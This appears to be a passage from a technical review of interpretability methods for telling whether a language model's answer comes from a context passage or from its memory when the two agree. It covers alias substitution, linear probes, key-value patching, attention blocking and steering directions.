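A hypothetical model, the *checker*, compares every passage with its memory. It copies the passage's answer if the two differ and answers from memory if they match. When Lyon replaces Paris in the passage, the checker always answers "Lyon", so its memorization ratio is 0, the same as that of a model that always copies. But when the passage gives Paris, the checker answers from memory. The passage did not supply the name, though it arguably helped by confirming it.

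When the passage agrees with memory, a model that reads the passage and one that relies on memory both answer "Paris", so their answers can't distinguish them. To get a different answer, a researcher has to edit the passage, remove it, or remove the fact from the model's weights. The passage and memory then no longer both support "Paris", so the result applies to the original case only if the model works the same way in both cases.

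Findings from cases where context and memory conflict may not apply when the two agree. Mueller describes networks in which one component takes over when an experimenter switches another off, so the altered network produces its answer by a different route. *Memory vs. Context?* recounts a 2025 study of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Some heads seemed to promote the passage's answer and others the remembered one, but they could switch roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. We therefore can't assume that a head has the same role when there is no conflict.

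### The same fact under another name

One way to detect context use is to change the wording of the answer in the passage but keep the fact. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre and colleagues did this by replacing names with aliases from Wikidata. In a passage about the gates of heaven, for example, "Saint Peter" becomes "Simon Peter". If a model always answers "Saint Peter" without the passage but answers "Simon Peter" with it, the name very likely came from the passage, even though the passage didn't contradict the model's memory.

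Longpre and colleagues wanted to know whether harmless rewording would cause errors, so they counted both the original name and its substitute as correct. Their T5 model gave the original name more often when the passage used another name for the same person than when it named a different person. Neither a passage about Simon Peter nor one about Mary Quant contains the name "Saint Peter", so the difference suggests that the identity of the person in the passage affected the answer. But the effect may come entirely from the conflict, if "Mary Quant" kept the model from giving a name it would otherwise have remembered. A passage with the name left blank would help separate these explanations.

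If a model repeats an alias from the passage, we learn where it got the wording, but it may have remembered the man and taken only the name from the passage. If it gives the original name, we learn less, because the checker would give that name, and so would a model that read "Simon Peter" and converted it to the more usual form. Some aliases, such as "Saint Peter the Apostle", contain the original name, so a model can also copy "Saint Peter" from the passage.

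The alias also has to be familiar enough for the model to recognize the person, but rare enough that the model wouldn't use it unprompted. If the model doesn't recognize the alias, the passage may seem to contradict its memory, and the test becomes an ordinary swap. Researchers can ask the model whether the two names refer to the same person and count how often it uses the alias without a passage. They also need to check the passages. Longpre and colleagues read a sample and found that the alias fitted the grammar in 86% of cases. The human reader picked out the intended answer in 80% of cases, compared with 91% for the original passages.

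### Training a probe on one source at a time

Activations may differ even when the words of the answer don't. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Here **h** is the list of activations, **w** and *b* are numbers learned from labeled examples, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the labels are "memory" and "context", *p* can be the probability that the answer came from memory, but correct labels are difficult to get.

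Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, created labeled examples by making only one source available at a time. They call their method AttriWiki, and it works as follows:

1. Choose a name in a Wikipedia passage and test in three ways whether the model can supply it from memory.
2. If any attempt succeeds, delete the name from the passage, so that the model has to remember it. If all three fail, leave the name in, so that the model has to read it.
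3. Add an unfinished sentence that calls for the name, and record the model's activations as it completes the sentence.
4. Train the probe to tell the remembered names from the ones the model read.

They did this for three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using at least 24,000 examples for each. The probes reached a macro-F1 of up to 0.96 (the average of the scores for the two labels, where 1 is perfect). Classifiers given only the passage text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording partly predicted the labels, but the activations contained much more information about them.

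Brink and colleagues then used questions that a model could answer either from memory or from the passage. The probe labeled 87.1% of the answers "context". When the passages were irrelevant, it labeled 92% of the answers "memory", so its labels didn't depend only on whether a passage was present.

Nobody knows the correct labels for the agreeing cases. In the probe's training examples, the passage contained the answer whenever the model had to read it there and lacked the answer whenever the model had to rely on memory. The probe may therefore have learned to detect whether the passage contains a suitable answer, regardless of whether the model uses it.

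A further control supports this worry. When the right answer appeared in an otherwise unrelated paragraph, accuracy fell to 72.4% for the linear probe and to 54.1%, close to guessing, for a more complex probe. If "memory" was the correct label throughout, the linear probe wrongly labeled about 28% of these answers "context". Some of those labels may have been right, though, because the researchers did not verify that the paragraphs were irrelevant.

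The figure of 87.1% is consistent with very different amounts of context use. Suppose the probe correctly labels 95% of the answers that a model takes from an agreeing passage. If it also labels 28% of remembered answers "context", then the model took about 88% of its answers from the passages. But a passage that states the answer may cause this error more often than an unrelated paragraph does. If the probe mislabels 85% of remembered answers instead, only about 21% of the answers came from the passages. We can't choose between these estimates without knowing the probe's error rate when context and memory agree.

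Passages that conflict with the model's memory provide a partial check, because the answer usually shows which source the model used. On such passages the AttriWiki probes scored 0.77 to 0.81, better than earlier probes trained on conflicts. Every passage contained a rival answer, so a probe that detected only whether the passage contained an answer would have labeled everything "context" and scored at most 0.5. The probes must have detected something related to which source the model followed.

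The probes may have identified the source of the model's answer by detecting that it was about to produce a word from the passage. That signal is enough when the passage conflicts with memory, but when they agree, an answer such as "Paris" is in the passage even if the model remembered it. The probes' success under conflict therefore doesn't show that they work under agreement.

Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *A Glitch in the Matrix?* that a model given a true description of Paris might locate the Eiffel Tower from the text, its memory, or a mixture of the two. They therefore wrote false passages, such as one placing the tower in Rome. They hid the subject's name from the model, restored parts of its original internal state, and measured how far the probability of its original answer recovered. A classifier trained on these measurements could tell with 92.8% accuracy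 whether GPT2-XL had followed the passage. But it learned from cases where the answer clearly came from one source, and it has no label for a mixture, which may be common when the two sources agree.

### Moving stored activations between runs

Another approach is to compare two runs that give the same answer, one with an agreeing document and one without. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) did this by copying part of a model's internal state from one run to another.

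As a model processes text, it stores two lists of numbers, a *key* and a *value*, for each token at every layer. The key affects how much later tokens draw on that token, and the value is the information they receive from it. Both depend on the earlier text, so a question about the capital of France produces different keys and values after a sentence about Paris than after a sentence about snow.

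The researchers started with 155 facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and the authors of books, and tested two OLMo and two Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The instructions told each model to use a relevant document and otherwise rely on its own knowledge. After the model had answered, they asked it whether the answer came from the document ("context") or its own knowledge ("knowledge"). They expected these responses:

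| Document | Answer | Reported source |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

They kept only the runs that matched these expectations, usually at least 92% of all runs. The experiment can therefore show what determines a model's report, but not how often such reports are accurate.

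The first experiment changed the document's stored keys and values after the model had answered but before it was asked about the source. None of the models' reports about the source changed, even though the models could quote the new document when asked. The models evidently did not produce these reports by rereading the document.

They then copied the keys and values of the question and answer from one run into another with an identical question and answer. For example, they copied them from a run with the Paris sentence into a run with the snow sentence. In the second run, the model still had only the snow sentence as its document, but it now reported "context". Every eligible report matched the source run, in all four models and in both directions. Copying from a run with the same kind of document changed no reports. With Wikipedia paragraphs instead of single sentences, 97.2% to 100%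 of the reports matched the source run.

The experiment therefore shows, without using a conflicting document, that an agreeing document leaves a trace that can affect what the model does later. The trace affected the report, but it may have had no part in producing "Paris". Afendulev and colleagues say it could represent the availability of evidence, its actual use, or both. The checker might carry the same trace after detecting that the document matched its memory.

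In three of the four models, copying only the question's keys and values changed 75% to 100% of the reports, while copying only the answer's changed at most 3%. Most of the relevant information was therefore in place before the model processed its answer. This is consistent with the trace forming when the model merely detects a relevant document. However, the question part included the position where the model predicts the first word of its answer, so the trace may also have formed as the model selected that word.

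The researchers also tried to vary models' use of the document without changing the document itself. They gave models a false document with instructions either to follow it or to prefer memory, and calculated the average difference in stored values between the two conditions. To correct for the effect of the instructions, they subtracted the difference found with an irrelevant document. Even when the document was true, applying the result to the answer's stored values changed reports from "context" to "knowledge" in 31% of cases for the smaller OLMo model and 77% for the smaller Qwen model.

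This is some evidence that a signal found when context and memory conflict also matters when they agree. But the models had answered "Tokyo" under one set of instructions and "Paris" under the other, so the signal may partly represent the answer instead of its source. The researchers also needed a false document to tell which source a model had followed, so their method has the same problem as the swap test.

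Another experiment changed the stored values while the model was answering, using the average difference between runs with true and irrelevant documents. When the document named Tokyo, this changed the answer from "Tokyo" to "Paris" in 71% of cases for OLMo and 51% for Qwen. The opposite change turned "Paris" into "Tokyo" in 85% of cases for OLMo and 73% for Qwen. The stored values can therefore affect whether the answer comes from the document or memory. If the document had named Paris, switching sources would have left the answer unchanged, so the test could not have detected the switch.

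Training a model to report its sources, as CREDIT does, would not solve the problem either, because we would first need to know the correct report for a document that agrees with the model's memory.

### Blocking the information from the passage

Researchers can also leave the passage in the prompt and block the information that flows from it to the answer. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, isolated this information using the way attention works. The output of an attention head at position *i* is a sum over earlier positions, so we can separate out the part that comes from the evidence, *E*:

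*B<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*s* ∈ *E*</sub> *α<sub>is</sub>* *v<sub>s</sub>*

Here *v<sub>s</sub>* is the information from token *s*, and *α<sub>is</sub>* is the weight the head gives it. Subtracting *B<sub>i</sub>* in every head and layer removes the direct contribution of the evidence.

When Chen and colleagues did this in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the models still correctly stated only 10% to 17% of the facts they had correctly stated from the evidence. In a related test, the models completed 26% to 42% of factual tasks correctly with the evidence blocked, and 74% to 98% with other text blocked. The evidence clearly mattered for most of these answers. But we can't tell from a rate for all facts together what happens to the facts a model already knows. The model can answer those from memory when the evidence is blocked, just as it can when someone deletes the passage.

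For known facts, the model's probabilities may be more useful than its answers. Chen and colleagues also measured the margin, in log probability, between the correct next token and its strongest competitor. In the factual tasks, blocking the evidence lowered Qwen2.5-7B's median margin from 8.2 to −1.1. Suppose blocking an agreeing sentence about the capital lowered the margin for "Paris" from 8 to 5, while blocking a sentence about the Atlantic coast lowered it only to 7.8. The model would still answer "Paris" each time, but we would have good evidence that the sentence about the capital had supported that answer.

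This would be a better test than comparing final answers, because it starts from a run with both sources present. A small drop would still be ambiguous, as it is for methods that delete text. Mueller explains that once one cause has pushed a component close to its maximum, a second adds little, so blocking either one has little effect. Another component may also compensate for the missing information. A large drop would be easier to interpret, though the sentence might have helped the model recall "Paris" instead of supplying the name.

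### A shared direction that also responds to irrelevant text

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, compared conflicting and agreeing passages more directly. They recorded a model's activations with and without a conflicting passage before the question, and calculated the average difference. Adding a multiple of this difference, called a *steering direction*, made the model answer from memory more often, and subtracting it made the model follow the passage more often. A direction found with one set of conflicts also worked on other sets with different kinds of facts and longer, more coherent passages.

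They then calculated a direction from agreeing passages and another from irrelevant ones in the same way, and tested all three directions on four sets of conflicts. The table shows averages over the four sets, and each steered figure is for steering toward the type of answer in its column heading.

| Passages used to find the direction | Remembered answer | Passage's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 41% | 50% |
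| Conflicting | 75% | 66% |
| Agreeing | 64% | 56% |
| Irrelevant | 65% | 55% |

The direction from agreeing passages also influenced which source the model followed under conflict, and the directions were geometrically similar, with cosine similarities of 0.875 to 0.899 (1 would mean the same direction). Much of this similarity may reflect only the presence of text before the question, because irrelevant passages, which contain no answer to use, produced a direction as effective as the one from agreeing passages. These results therefore don't establish that models use agreeing and conflicting passages in much the same way. The extra effect of the direction from conflicting passages suggests that conflict adds something that agreement does not.

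Steering toward memory can also lower accuracy when there is no conflict. On questions that a model had answered correctly without a conflicting passage, accuracy fell from 100% to between 81% and 98%, depending on the dataset. This drop is hard to explain if the direction only makes the model answer from memory, since memory already supplied the right answer. A wrong answer after steering could therefore mean that the intervention disrupted the model, not that the original answer came from the passage.

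### Testing the methods where the source is known

All these methods lack a set of agreeing cases where we already know how the model produced its answer. Mueller suggests building small networks that contain overdetermination and preemption by design, to check whether methods find the causes. Here, researchers could build one network that always copies from the passage and another that works like the checker. Both would give the same answers when the passage agreed with memory, and a useful probe or blocking test would have to tell them apart. If a method failed on these simple networks, we would have little reason to trust its labels for ordinary agreeing passages, though passing would not guarantee that it works on a large language model.
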